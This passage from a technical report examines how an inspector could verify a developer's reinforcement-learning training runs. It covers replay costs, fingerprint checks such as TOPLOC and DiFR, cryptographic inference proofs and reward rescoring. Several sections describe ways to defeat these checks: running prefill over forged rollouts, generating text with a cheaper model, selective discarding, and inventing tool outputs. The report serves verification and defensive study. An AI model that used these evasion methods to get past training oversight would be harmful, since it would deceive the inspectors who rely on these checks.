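The ratio is 13 at *r* = 90% and 27 at *r* = 95%. With Beam's split of GPUs, it is about 7. The formula also covers runs that discard rollouts, because discarding raises *r*. If a run generates 2.4 tokens for each token it trains on, for example, generation takes 96*N*, *r* is 83% and the ratio is 7.7.

The ratio is sensitive to the assumed decoding rate. It falls to 2.7 at 10% of peak, where generation takes 20*N*, and rises to 6.7 at 2.5%, where generation takes 80*N*. Iso and colleagues report separate timings for each stage, which provide a check. The table gives these timings as multiples of the update time.

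| Stage | Assumed rates | Measured, reasoning version | Measured, base version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Log-probabilities | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Update | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole step | 4 | 5.9 | 4.8 |

If these runs used every rollout and their updates ran at 40% of peak, the timings imply that decoding averaged 3 to 4% of peak, including idle time, so the assumed 5% is slightly optimistic for them. The formula's predictions are also slightly low. With the measured values of *r*, it gives 4.8 and 3.9 instead of 5.9 and 4.8, mainly because the log-probability pass took more than half as long as the update, not a third as long as the formula assumes.

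The formula is less accurate when scoring is slow, because it counts all time outside generation as time spent running the model. For Gao and colleagues' code run, where *r* is 66%, the formula gives a ratio of 3.9. If the 21% they attribute to training includes the log-probability pass, the true ratio is about 6.3.

These ratios apply to equal numbers of trained tokens. Like the operation counts, they don't change the verification overhead within the RL stage. The absolute machine time can be small for a small model. One step of Iso and colleagues' reasoning run used 32 GPUs for 185 seconds, or 1.65 GPU-hours, of which generation took 1.19.

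### Avoiding the idle time

A verifier can often keep its GPUs busier than the developer could, because it doesn't have to run the steps in order. During training, the next step's rollouts need weights that the current update has not yet produced. After the run, a GPU that finishes its part of one sampled step can load the saved weights for another and continue. If the developer didn't save a checkpoint at every step, the verifier can first recover the missing weights by repeating the updates on the recorded rollouts.

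Rollouts from steps with different weights cannot share a decoding batch, so this schedule removes the waiting but still leaves small batches at the end of each step. The transcript records the length of every rollout, which the developer could only guess before generating them. The verifier can therefore put a step's longest rollouts together on a few GPUs from the start and use the other GPUs for something else.

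Developers have saved a lot of machine time with similar scheduling, even without knowing the lengths in advance. Gao and colleagues postponed prompts that produced long responses and ran them together in separate rounds, which alone made training 1.48 times faster. Zhang and colleagues started more rollouts than they needed and trained on the short ones first. This cut the idle share from 74% to less than 6%. Both methods changed the order of the training examples, whereas a verifier can reschedule the work without affecting the result.

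Cheng and colleagues' measurements suggest how much a verifier could save by avoiding the time GPUs spend waiting. If rollouts take 75% of a step and the GPUs wait for half of that time, repeating the step without the waiting takes 62.5% of the original machine time, and the ratio to pretraining falls from 5.3 to 3.3. If the half they report is half of the whole step, not just of the rollouts, the repeat takes 50%.

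A verifier that can wait longer could also save GPU time by using fewer GPUs than the developer, so that each one decodes a larger batch. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of GPUs, they got a speedup of only 1.2 to 1.3 times, so total GPU time rose by more than half. Zhang and colleagues put a typical rollout stage for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 15 to 20 minutes, so a verifier could probably accept a slower repeat.

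A verifier can save little by rescheduling generation if the developers have already removed most of the waiting. *Olmo 3*'s rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens against a limit of 32,000, so waiting for fixed batches to finish would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. Its developers avoided this by changing how they scheduled generation. Decoding would still be slow for a verifier repeating such a run.

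### What exact replay costs

Regeneration is a simple test only if an honest re-run produces the same tokens, and rounding noise can prevent this. The noise arises largely because the order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on which other requests share the batch.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated 512 tokens for each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then in changing batches. The two outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost no tokens matched after the first difference. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on the system changed the text of the answers to 37% of mathematics problems with one model and 60% with another. Reasoning rollouts are often much longer than 512 tokens, so they have more chances to diverge.

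The verifier could try to reproduce the developer's batches exactly, since most of the software routines give the same result for batches of the same shape. But it would then have to repeat the small batches at the end of each step, losing much of the machine time saved by rescheduling. Alternatively, both sides could generate text with software whose results do not depend on the batch.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for the first widely discussed deterministic inference software, which Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, reduced this to about 34%. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36% when processing large sets of requests, and by 56% in a test with 11 simultaneous requests.

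The loss can be greater for large models. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that batch-independent routines reduced throughput by up to 74%. In one test with 32 requests, these routines increased the time for a decoding step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

Two newer approaches keep the fast routines. Gond and colleagues decode normally, then replay short stretches of the text in fixed-shape batches and regenerate anything that differs. Even when every request had to be reproducible, they recomputed at most 11% of the tokens, and the system was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of their workloads. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and pad every decoding batch to the same size, which reduced the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6.

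Detent, the system built by Xin and colleagues, comes closest to normal speed. It fixes the few settings that let the batch affect which routine runs, after tuning them for the expected workload. In tests on three models with up to 70 billion parameters, all 512 seeded rollouts for each model replayed bit for bit in different batches, at 84 to 92% of normal throughput. Their comparison implies that SGLang's deterministic mode reached 65 to 80%. That mode's rollouts also changed when a request with different sampling settings joined the batch.

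The developer uses most of this machine time because it has to generate every rollout reproducibly, while the verifier repeats only a sample. If generation takes *s* times as long as normal, the RL step lengthens by *r*(*s* − 1). The table applies this formula to the measurements, most of which come from serving tests rather than RL runs.

| Method | *s* | Longer step at *r* = 67% | Longer step at *r* = 90% |
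|---|---|---|---|
| Detent, rollouts (Xin and colleagues) | 1.09–1.19 | 6–13% | 8–18% |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, rollouts (implied by Xin and colleagues) | 1.25–1.55 | 17–37% | 23–49% |
| Padded batches, one decoding step (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.68 | 45% | 61% |
| Batch-independent routines, worst case (Zhao and colleagues) | 3.85 | 190% | 256% |

Even with Detent, reproducible generation would add more machine time to the run than a verifier would by repeating one step in a hundred. The developer would have to spend that time before anyone had checked any steps.

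Some developers may want reproducible generation anyway. RL can become unstable when the generating and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens, and reproducible generation can remove that mismatch. When Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without Detent, the run collapsed, and the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. With Detent, the probabilities matched exactly and the reward reached 0.843, but the run took 18% longer per token, mostly because training was slower. In another run with an 8-billion-parameter model, Detent lengthened generation by only 3% per token.

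Exact replay also restricts the inspector's choice of hardware. Xin and colleagues guarantee matching results only for the same model, settings and deployment, which includes the type of GPU and how the model is divided among GPUs. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee has similar limits. An inspector checking the declared mathematics stage would therefore need a cluster that matches the developer's, including the software version. Xin and colleagues have not yet tested Detent on agentic RL, where long contexts and small final batches make fast, reproducible generation harder.

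## Checking recorded rollouts without generating them again

If the developer has recorded the text of a rollout, a verifier can check it without decoding it again. The verifier runs prefill over the text with the declared weights and checks whether the results are consistent with the record. If prefill runs at 40% of a chip's peak and decoding at 5%, as assumed earlier, this check takes an eighth of the machine time that generation took.

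The check also avoids the main difficulty of exact replay, because the context at every position is the recorded text. The results of the two computations therefore stay close even in a long rollout. The developer doesn't need slower, reproducible generation software. The verifier can use a different type of chip, as long as the comparison allows for small numerical differences.

### TOPLOC: comparing the model's internal values

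*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it calculates the next-token probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B this list has 4,096 entries and takes up about 8 kilobytes per token, too much to store for every rollout. TOPLOC stores only a fingerprint of the largest entries, because rounding disturbs them least. Small entries often arise when two large numbers nearly cancel, which leaves mostly rounding error.

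Ong and colleagues compared hidden states from decoding and from prefill for one late token in each of 2,000 responses. A chip stores each entry of a hidden state as an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The exponents of the 128 largest entries matched 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 entries.

The method works as follows.

1. During generation, the developer's software takes the hidden state once every 32 tokens and finds the 128 entries with the largest magnitude.
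2. It encodes the positions and values of these entries as a polynomial. For any 128 points at different positions there is a polynomial of degree 127 or less that passes through all of them, so the software needs to store only its 128 coefficients, at two bytes each. It works with whole numbers modulo a suitable *m*, which avoids further rounding. Together with *m*, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space that the full hidden states would need.
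3. The verifier runs prefill over the prompt and the recorded text, finds its own 128 largest entries for the same token, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to recover the developer's values. If a position was not on the developer's list, the polynomial gives an arbitrary number there, which will usually not match.
4. The verifier counts the entries whose exponents differ and measures the mantissa differences among the rest. With 16-bit numbers, it rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mean mantissa difference is above 10, or if the median is above 8.

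Ong and colleagues tested the thresholds on several models, two types of GPU and three implementations of attention. The thresholds separated honest runs from altered ones by a wide margin, and the method made no errors in these tests.

| Comparison | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs or attention software | 28 at most |
| Threshold for rejection | More than 38 |
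| Same model with an undisclosed system prompt | 67 at least |
| Different model | 125 at least |

Smaller changes are harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was narrow, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates to a model are much harder to detect than a change of model. Consecutive checkpoints in an RL run differ by such updates, so TOPLOC may not reveal which of several neighbouring checkpoints generated a rollout.

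Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, made the fingerprints more sensitive. Their method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix, which both sides generate from a shared seed, and stores the few numbers that result. It needed only two tokens to reliably detect a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, and it used 25 to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints.

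However, a fingerprint of this kind shows only that the declared model computes these internal values when given this text, not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues call it a proof of "reconstructability". In the running example, the developer could write false mathematics solutions, run prefill over them with the declared weights and record valid fingerprints.

### Token-DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

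Karvonen and colleagues also devised a test of how each token was chosen. At each position, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Most generation software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier that knows the seed can add the same numbers to its own scores and work out which token the software should have picked.

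If token *i* has score *ℓ*ᵢ and random number *g*ᵢ, and the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice is) is *T*, its total is

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ.

The verifier finds the token with the highest total and subtracts the recorded token's total from it. The difference is zero when the two tokens are the same. If the highest total is 14.31, a recorded token with a total of 14.30 is probably the result of rounding, but a total of 9 is hard to explain that way. The test caps each difference so that a few extreme values don't dominate, then compares the average over many tokens with the average from honest runs.

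In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test distinguished a 4-bit model from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (an AUC of 1 means perfect separation). It detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache of earlier results, because the altered model still picked the same token most of the time. A single reasoning rollout is often longer than that, although Karvonen and colleagues tested responses of at most 512 tokens.

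The wrong-seed result matters most for an inspector looking for forgeries, because a fabricated rollout is text that the seed would not have produced. A wholly invented solution should therefore fail the check within a few hundred tokens. A forger who changes one token and lets the model generate the rest is harder to detect, because averaging dilutes the single large difference. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar problem, a bug that replaced the chosen token 1% of the time. For one model, averaging missed the subtlest version, but statistics that give more weight to rare large differences detected it.

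Hardware also affects which alterations the test can detect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest runs on different GPUs varied enough to hide the smallest alterations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. These alterations became detectable again when the test ran on the same type of GPU with the same software.

Token-DiFR needs only the text and the seed, not fingerprints, and it adds no work to generation. A developer that uses another sampling method needs a version of the test designed for that method, and Karvonen and colleagues describe several such versions.

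### Checks in working RL systems

*INTELLECT-2* used forward-pass checks throughout a real training run. The contributors' software computed TOPLOC fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU continued generating, which reduced throughput by about 1%. Validators checked a random subset of the submitted files, usually within a minute. In the run with shorter rollouts, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the organisers distributed the new weights, and a full verified batch was ready after about 22 minutes, so checking was only a small part of the wait.

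Besides the fingerprints, the validators checked several things that a contributor might manipulate:

- **Choice of problems.** A contributor could have saved work by picking easy problems. The software therefore chose them with a seed computed from the contributor's address, the step number and the number of files already submitted, and validators repeated the choice.
- **Early stopping.** A rollout had to reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
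- **A cheaper model.** If a small model writes the text and the large model only computes the fingerprints, the large model gives many of the tokens a probability near zero. Validators looked for this pattern.

If a file failed, the system penalised the contributor and removed it from the pool. Contributors didn't know which files the validators would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

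Templar Research's *grail-v0* is a similar system, first used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its fingerprints take 4 bytes per token, half the size of TOPLOC's. The software takes the 32 largest entries of the hidden state, sorts each by sign and into one of 16 size classes, multiplies the class numbers by random coefficients and adds the results. The sum can take 121,921 values, of which the validator accepts at most 201, so a random guess passes 0.16% of the time. The chance of passing at all 16 tested positions by guessing is about 1 in 2¹⁴⁸.

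That figure applies only to someone who guesses. Early in the project, contributors found ways to produce valid fingerprints without guessing, even though they were cheating. Some generated the text with a small model and used the correct model only for prefill. Others changed the first few tokens of a solution to slip in the answer, so the model hardly needed to reason and the solutions became much shorter.

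Templar Research responded by testing the probabilities that the correct model assigns to the recorded tokens, both over the whole rollout and near its start. The most useful statistic was the 10th percentile, which drops when many tokens are improbable. This test sometimes flags honest rollouts, so a contributor is banned only if a large share of its sampled rollouts fail. A single bad fingerprint, however, leads to an immediate ban of about two hours. Training doesn't wait for the results, so the trainer may use a false rollout for one six-minute window before validators detect it. This did not destabilise learning in Templar Research's experiments.

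*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes the same fingerprint in RL runs with 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming tasks. According to the paper, the check prevents contributors from using outdated checkpoints. Given Ong and colleagues' warning about slight updates, it can probably tell checkpoints many steps apart from each other more easily than consecutive ones.

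These systems defend against people who want to do less work for their payment. They gain little from cheating if they must run the correct model to pass the check. The developer in the running example isn't trying to save compute, and running prefill over forged rollouts would take far less compute than generating real ones.

### How much machine time the check saves

A verifier that re-runs an RL step has to process the rollouts anyway. At the assumed rates, the update takes 15*N* per trained token and the log-probability pass takes 5*N*, where *N* is the number of active parameters. In synchronous training, the log-probability pass uses the same weights that generated the rollouts, so it already produces the scores and hidden states that Token-DiFR and TOPLOC use. Checking the rollouts therefore adds almost no compute. The verifier skips generation, which takes 40*N*, so verifying the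 step takes 20*N*, or 33% of the 60*N* it took to run.

The verifier repeats everything except the rollouts. If rollouts take a fraction *r* of the step's machine time, verification takes 1 − *r* of it, or 10% when *r* = 90%. The saving grows with *r* because slow decoding adds machine time to the step but not to the check.

Iso and colleagues got similar results when they timed their runs. The update and the log-probability pass together took 27% of the step time for the reasoning model and 33% for the base model.

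Checking an RL step using its recorded rollouts takes 20*N* compute, while re-running a pretraining step on the same number of tokens takes 15*N*. The RL step therefore takes only about a third more compute to verify, even if it took many times more to run.

The estimate assumes that prefill is eight times faster than decoding, but Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage at three to five times in practice. With that smaller advantage, generation would take only 15*N* to 25*N*, and verification would take 44 to 57% of the step. *INTELLECT-2* reports an advantage of up to a hundredfold. If prefill ran at 40% of peak, a hundredfold advantage would mean that decoding ran at 0.4%, which is plausible for some contributors' machines but not for a well-run cluster.

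#### When the verifier needs another pass

In asynchronous training, rollouts come from older weights. In *INTELLECT-2*, those weights were at least two steps old, while the log-probability pass used the weights at the start of the update. A verifier then needs a separate 5*N* pass with the older weights, which brings the total to 25*N*.

The verifier may also need this pass in synchronous training if generation and training use different software. Karvonen and colleagues found that honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B in two different programs differed about as much as if one run had used an 8-bit cache. If the verifier relied on the training software's log-probabilities for such a model, it would have to tolerate more noise and might miss small alterations.

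| Rollout share | Verification without an extra pass | Verification with an extra pass |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 42% |
| 82% (Beam's split of GPUs) | 18% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 6% |

Partial rollouts, such as those in *RollVerify*, complicate the check further, because the verifier has to test each segment with the weights that generated it. The compute this takes depends on whether the system kept or recomputed its cache when the weights changed. If it kept the old cache, the verifier can switch weights at the same points and process the text once. If it recomputed the cache, the verifier has to process all the earlier text again for each segment. For a rollout with three equal segments, the verifier processes a third of the text, then two thirds, then all of it, which adds up to two full passes. The transcript therefore also has to record how the system handled the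 cache.

#### Including discarded rollouts

The figures so far assume that the developer trained on everything it generated. A verifier should also test discarded rollouts, at 5*N* per token. If the developer generated *G* tokens for each one it trained on, checking all of them takes

20*N* + 5*N*(*G* − 1)

per trained token, while running the step took 20*N* + 40*N* × *G*. For a *G* of 2.4, the verifier needs 27*N* against the developer's 116*N*, or 23%. For a *G* of 4, it needs 19%. As *G* rises further, the share approaches 12.5%, the ratio of prefill to decoding time. A high rollout share therefore saves the verifier less when it comes from discarding than when it comes from slow decoding.

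The verifier can also test individual rollouts without repeating the update. When *G* is 1, testing 1% of all rollouts takes about 0.08% of the RL stage's machine time, and verifying 1% of the steps takes 0.33%. The verifier could therefore test rollouts from many more steps than it re-runs, but it would need the weights for each of those steps, including any it has to recover by repeating updates.

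### Cryptographic proofs

Forward-pass checks require the verifier to have the weights, the text and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that ordinary customers of an AI company have none of these. An inspector could have all of them inside a trusted cluster like the one Shavit proposed. If the developer refused to load its weights there, it could supply a cryptographic proof that the text came from a model with a published commitment (similar to a hash of its weights).

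Such proofs used to be far too slow to be practical. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM took 986 seconds to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to validate it, and they extrapolate to 23 and 18 days for a response of 2,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues instead describe the two figures as the time to commit to the computation and the time to prove it. Their reading fits better with a test in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), where zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The extrapolation also assumes a separate proof for each token, but one proof can cover a whole recorded text.

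Newer systems are much faster. The table shows what they achieved on different hardware, so the times are not directly comparable.

| System | Model | Coverage | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds, one H100 |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 parts of the computation, with room for 8 tokens | 1,259 seconds, CPUs |

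*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof covers every generated token, including how it was sampled from a fixed seed, so it would establish much the same thing as Token-DiFR without tolerating any numerical differences. But the proofs aren't fully private, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

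FlashProve does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced it and suggests that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". The 58.8 seconds in the table, which *Maverick* (2026) cites, is for a single proof. In batches of 24, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second, or 9 seconds per 1,024-token window. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times that of prefill. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling, so it wouldn't show whether the model had chosen the text.

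These multiples are high even for rollouts. If computing each token takes 5*N*, Sable's proofs would take 205*N* to 250*N* per token and FlashProve's 355*N* to 465*N*, compared with 60*N* for the whole RL step. Proving 1% of the rollouts would add about 3 to 4% to the machine time of the RL stage with Sable and 6 to 8% with FlashProve. Testing the same rollouts by prefill would add 0.08%.

Proving only part of each computation takes less time. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the model's computation into chunks, and the developer commits to the values passing between them. The verifier waits for this commitment before choosing which chunks the developer must prove. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving 7 of 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them.

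For Llama-2-70B, the developer had to prove the first and last chunks and three chosen at random from the other 161, so a single false chunk among those 161 had a 1.9% chance of being selected. The verifier took 46 seconds and didn't need the model's weights. However, generating the text with the integer version of the model took 97.4% of the total time, which implies a run of at least 13 hours for a very short text.

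Sable, FlashProve and Lim and Yong's system all prove the output of an integer version of the model, because ordinary rounding doesn't fit the mathematics of the proofs. The integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86% of positions in Solberg's test, and at 85% for Lim and Yong's 1.1-billion-parameter model. A developer would have to generate its rollouts with the integer version for the proofs to apply.

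Song's system avoids this by proving randomly chosen parts of the original computation, within a tolerance for rounding. By default, it guarantees only that less than half of the computation and fewer than half of the tokens are wrong. That guarantee is enough to show that a company served the advertised model, but a forger could alter many tokens without exceeding the limit. Proving one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

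Proofs of the rollouts also do not verify the update. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs of training that take 16 to 131 seconds per 512-token sample for models of up to 13 billion parameters. An inspector with access to the weights would do better to repeat the update and check the rollouts with a forward pass. Cryptographic proofs are worth considering mainly where the developer will not give that access.

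### What the check leaves unproved

#### Sampling without a fixed seed

If the developer did not fix a seed, the verifier has to rely on whether the recorded tokens look probable. Karvonen and colleagues recommend cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the tokens are, on average, under the model. It needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some alterations, and a dishonest developer can defeat it. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average cross-entropy matched the original model's, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

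A determined developer could get past the probability tests in both *INTELLECT-2* and grail. The developer has the declared weights, so it can run the tests itself and record only the false rollouts that pass. In the mathematics example, it could write many versions of a false solution and keep one whose probabilities are typical of the declared model and that also moves the weights in the desired direction.

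A fixed seed removes most of this freedom, but only if the developer can't choose the seed after seeing the results. The verifier could supply a random number during the run, as Baker and colleagues suggest. The developer could then derive each rollout's seed from that number and the step, problem and rollout numbers, so that every recorded rollout would have exactly one permitted seed.

Rounding differences still leave a forger some room to alter a rollout. If up to 2% of tokens differ in honest runs, the verifier would have to accept near-tied alternatives at up to about 200 places in a 10,000-token rollout. A forger could choose between the alternatives at each place, and every choice would change the text that follows. Matching the developer's hardware and software would reduce the number of these places, and exact replay would eliminate them.

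#### Selective discarding

A developer can also steer training without falsifying any rollouts, by discarding those that don't push the weights in the desired direction. Every rollout it keeps passes the forward-pass check, because the declared model generated it from the permitted seed. A developer that generates 16 solutions to a problem and keeps eight can choose from 12,870 selections for that problem alone. It is unclear how far such selection could move a model towards the results of hidden agentic training, since the rollouts would all still be genuine attempts at mathematics.

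Honest developers also filter their rollouts, so inspectors can't simply forbid discarding. In grail, contributors generate three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. The trainer drops groups whose rollouts all have equal rewards, ranks the remaining groups by reward per token and by how widely their advantages vary, and keeps the top fraction.

The inspector can instead require the developer to declare the rule before the run and to record every rollout, including those it discards. If the seeds are numbered, a missing rollout leaves a gap in the sequence. The verifier can then apply the rule to the recorded scores and check whether it selects the same rollouts. This takes very little compute for grail's rule, which depends only on rewards and lengths. The verifier also has to test a sample of the discarded rollouts by prefill, because otherwise the developer could hide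 an unwanted rollout by recording a false one in its place.

Rules that depend on timing, such as Beam's time limit, are harder to check. Selection in *INTELLECT-2* also depended partly on which contributors finished first. A dishonest developer could say that an unwanted rollout had timed out, and the verifier could not disprove this from the recorded text. The verifier could regenerate a sample of these rollouts from their seeds to see whether they were unusually long, but this would take the full compute of decoding them. A rule based on token count would be easier to check.

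#### Text the model did not write

A forward-pass check tests only how the model continued after replies from tools and environments. A developer could invent a program's output and still pass, so the verifier has to test separately whether the replies are real.

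## Re-running environments and rescoring rewards

The verifier has to check each rollout's score as well as the model's text. In agentic tasks, it also has to check the replies from the model's tools. Much of this additional checking runs on CPUs, not GPUs.

A false score can do as much damage as a false rollout, because it changes the advantages of the whole group. In *INTELLECT-2*, the contributors' machines scored the rollouts, using a symbolic checker for mathematics and unit tests for code. The validators tested the generated text in several ways, but their only published check on rewards was that each value lay within fixed bounds, so a contributor who reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would have passed it.

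### Rescoring a finished rollout

The table lists the common ways of scoring, roughly from cheapest to most expensive to repeat.

| Scoring method | What the transcript must contain besides the rollout | What a repeat uses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a mathematics answer | Reference answer, matching code | Ordinary processor, milliseconds |
| Unit tests | Tests, software versions, execution conditions | Ordinary processor, seconds to minutes |
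| Reward model | The reward model's weights and input format | GPU, one forward pass |
| Language-model judge | The judge's weights, instructions, seed and written verdict | GPU, one forward pass plus decoding |
| Agentic task in a sandbox | Starting files, every command and reply, final tests | Ordinary processors and waiting time, for up to many minutes |

#### Mathematics answers

Matching an answer takes so little time that the verifier can rescore every rollout in the run. Assuming one comparison takes 10 milliseconds, rescoring a million rollouts takes 2.8 processor-hours. Computing rewards took 5% of the step in the *RollPacker* mathematics run, but a verifier can score rollouts while its GPUs do other work.

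The developer has to commit to the reference answers before the run. Otherwise it could change an answer afterwards to match a rollout it wanted to reward. With that commitment, the inspector in the running example can confirm every reward in the declared mathematics stage with almost no compute.

#### Unit tests

Whether a program passes its tests can depend on the machine that runs them. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the service that Amazon uses to run sandboxes for agentic RL. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the model's code can run without affecting other systems. They graded the reference solutions to the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified under varying conditions, and 15 passed under some but failed under others. Eleven of these depended on internet access and four on the processors available. In a larger set of 2,401 tasks, 115 solutions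 (4.8%) gave results that depended on the conditions.

A verifier who used different settings could therefore mistake an honest record for a false one. The transcript has to include the network rules, processor and memory limits, user account, time limit, time zone, random seed and exact software, including any bugs. Amazon's production runs used a version that could report a failed command as successful, so a verifier with the corrected version would sometimes get a different reply.

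Rescoring under matching conditions hardly changes the results. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues graded 2,103 solutions twice in fresh sandboxes, and every solution got the same verdict both times. If the verifier has matched the original settings, even a low rate of mismatches would therefore be suspicious.

Before training, Amazon's team tests each task by grading the reference solution, which should pass, and an empty solution, which should fail, twice each. The four gradings take 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, or roughly one to two minutes each, including sandbox startup. At the list prices that Yan and colleagues quote, a sandbox with two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory costs $0.10 to $0.20 an hour, depending on whether processors or memory determine its share of the machine. One grading therefore costs less than one cent.

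#### Reward models

A reward model scores a finished rollout with a forward pass, which takes 5 units of machine time per parameter per token at the rates assumed earlier. A reward model as large as the trained model adds 5*N* to the 20*N* needed to verify a step. A 7-billion-parameter reward model adds only 1.1*N* if the trained model has 32 billion parameters.

Rounding changes the score slightly, so the verifier needs a tolerance. It should apply the tolerance to the raw scores rather than the advantages, because the advantage formula divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight scores in a group are nearly equal, a tiny rounding difference can change the advantages a lot. Once the recorded scores have passed, the verifier should repeat the update using those scores rather than its own.

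#### Language-model judges

A judge writes an assessment before it gives a score, so repeating its work in full requires decoding. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter judge reads a 10,000-token rollout by a 32-billion-parameter model and writes 500 tokens. At the assumed rates, rerunning the judge takes 2.6% of the machine time the RL step spent on that rollout. The verifier can instead apply the forward-pass check to the judge's recorded assessment, which takes 1.9%. The saving is small because reading the rollout takes most of the time.

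Developers may set aside far more hardware than scoring requires. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic RL system developed with Alibaba. In one test, they reserved four of 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter scoring model. Those four averaged 7.4% utilisation, equivalent to about 0.3 of a fully used GPU, or 1% of the total. In another test, moving the scoring from dedicated GPUs to a shared service raised utilisation from 6% to 88%. A verifier could similarly collect the scoring work from many sampled steps and run it together.

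### How much sandbox time agentic training uses

In agentic tasks, the verifier may have to repeat a series of commands before it can run the final tests. *RollArt* reports timings for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench tasks with 32 GPUs. A normal step took 366 seconds on average. Generation took 54% of that time, training 23% and starting sandboxes 15%. The remaining 8% or so went to commands, scoring and other overheads.

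In steps where environments failed, the average rose to 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes took 78% of the rollout time. Gao and colleagues report that such failures occurred in about one in ten production steps, mainly because many machines were downloading software at once. After they added caches for these downloads, more than 99.99% of sandboxes started within a minute.

The number of sandboxes has grown quickly:

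- *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a system that supports more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time, with over 25,000 software images. An image is a stored copy of the files and programs with which a sandbox starts.
- *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a capacity of tens of thousands.
- *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training the model raised demand to millions of concurrent sandboxes.

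Amazon's figures also allow an estimate of processor time. Its service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs. About 1.24 million of the sandboxes were for rollouts, and most of the rest were for grading. The runs took 21,407 GPU-hours, and Yan and colleagues estimate 3.30 to 3.75 sandbox-hours per GPU-hour. If that ratio applied to every run, the total was about 71,000 to 80,000 sandbox-hours, or 141,000 to 161,000 reserved processor-hours at two virtual processors per sandbox. Yan and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the GPUs.

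In a sample of rollouts, the sandbox was idle 74 to 91% of the time while the model generated the next action. A verifier already has the commands, so it can send each one as soon as the previous one finishes and would need only 9 to 26% of the original sandbox time. The totals imply an average rollout of three and a half to four minutes, so replaying one would take roughly 20 to 60 seconds.

Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured similar times without running a model. They work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes. A fixed script of 150 actions took 23.4 to 42.5 seconds, including start-up, on four kinds of platform. At those speeds, a million rollouts would take 6,495 to 11,811 machine-hours.

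Commands that build software or run long tests can take much longer. Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026), in *TVCACHE*, found median times of 8 to 36 seconds per call on terminal tasks, compared with 57 milliseconds for database queries. Tool calls took up on average 43% of rollout time on terminal tasks and 7% on database tasks. An estimate of sandbox costs therefore has to start from the tasks in the run.

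A verifier can start sandboxes faster than the developer could, because it knows in advance which images it needs. It can group rollouts by image and download each image once per machine. Each of Amazon's runs used only 24 to 88 task images. In a separate set of gradings, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy.

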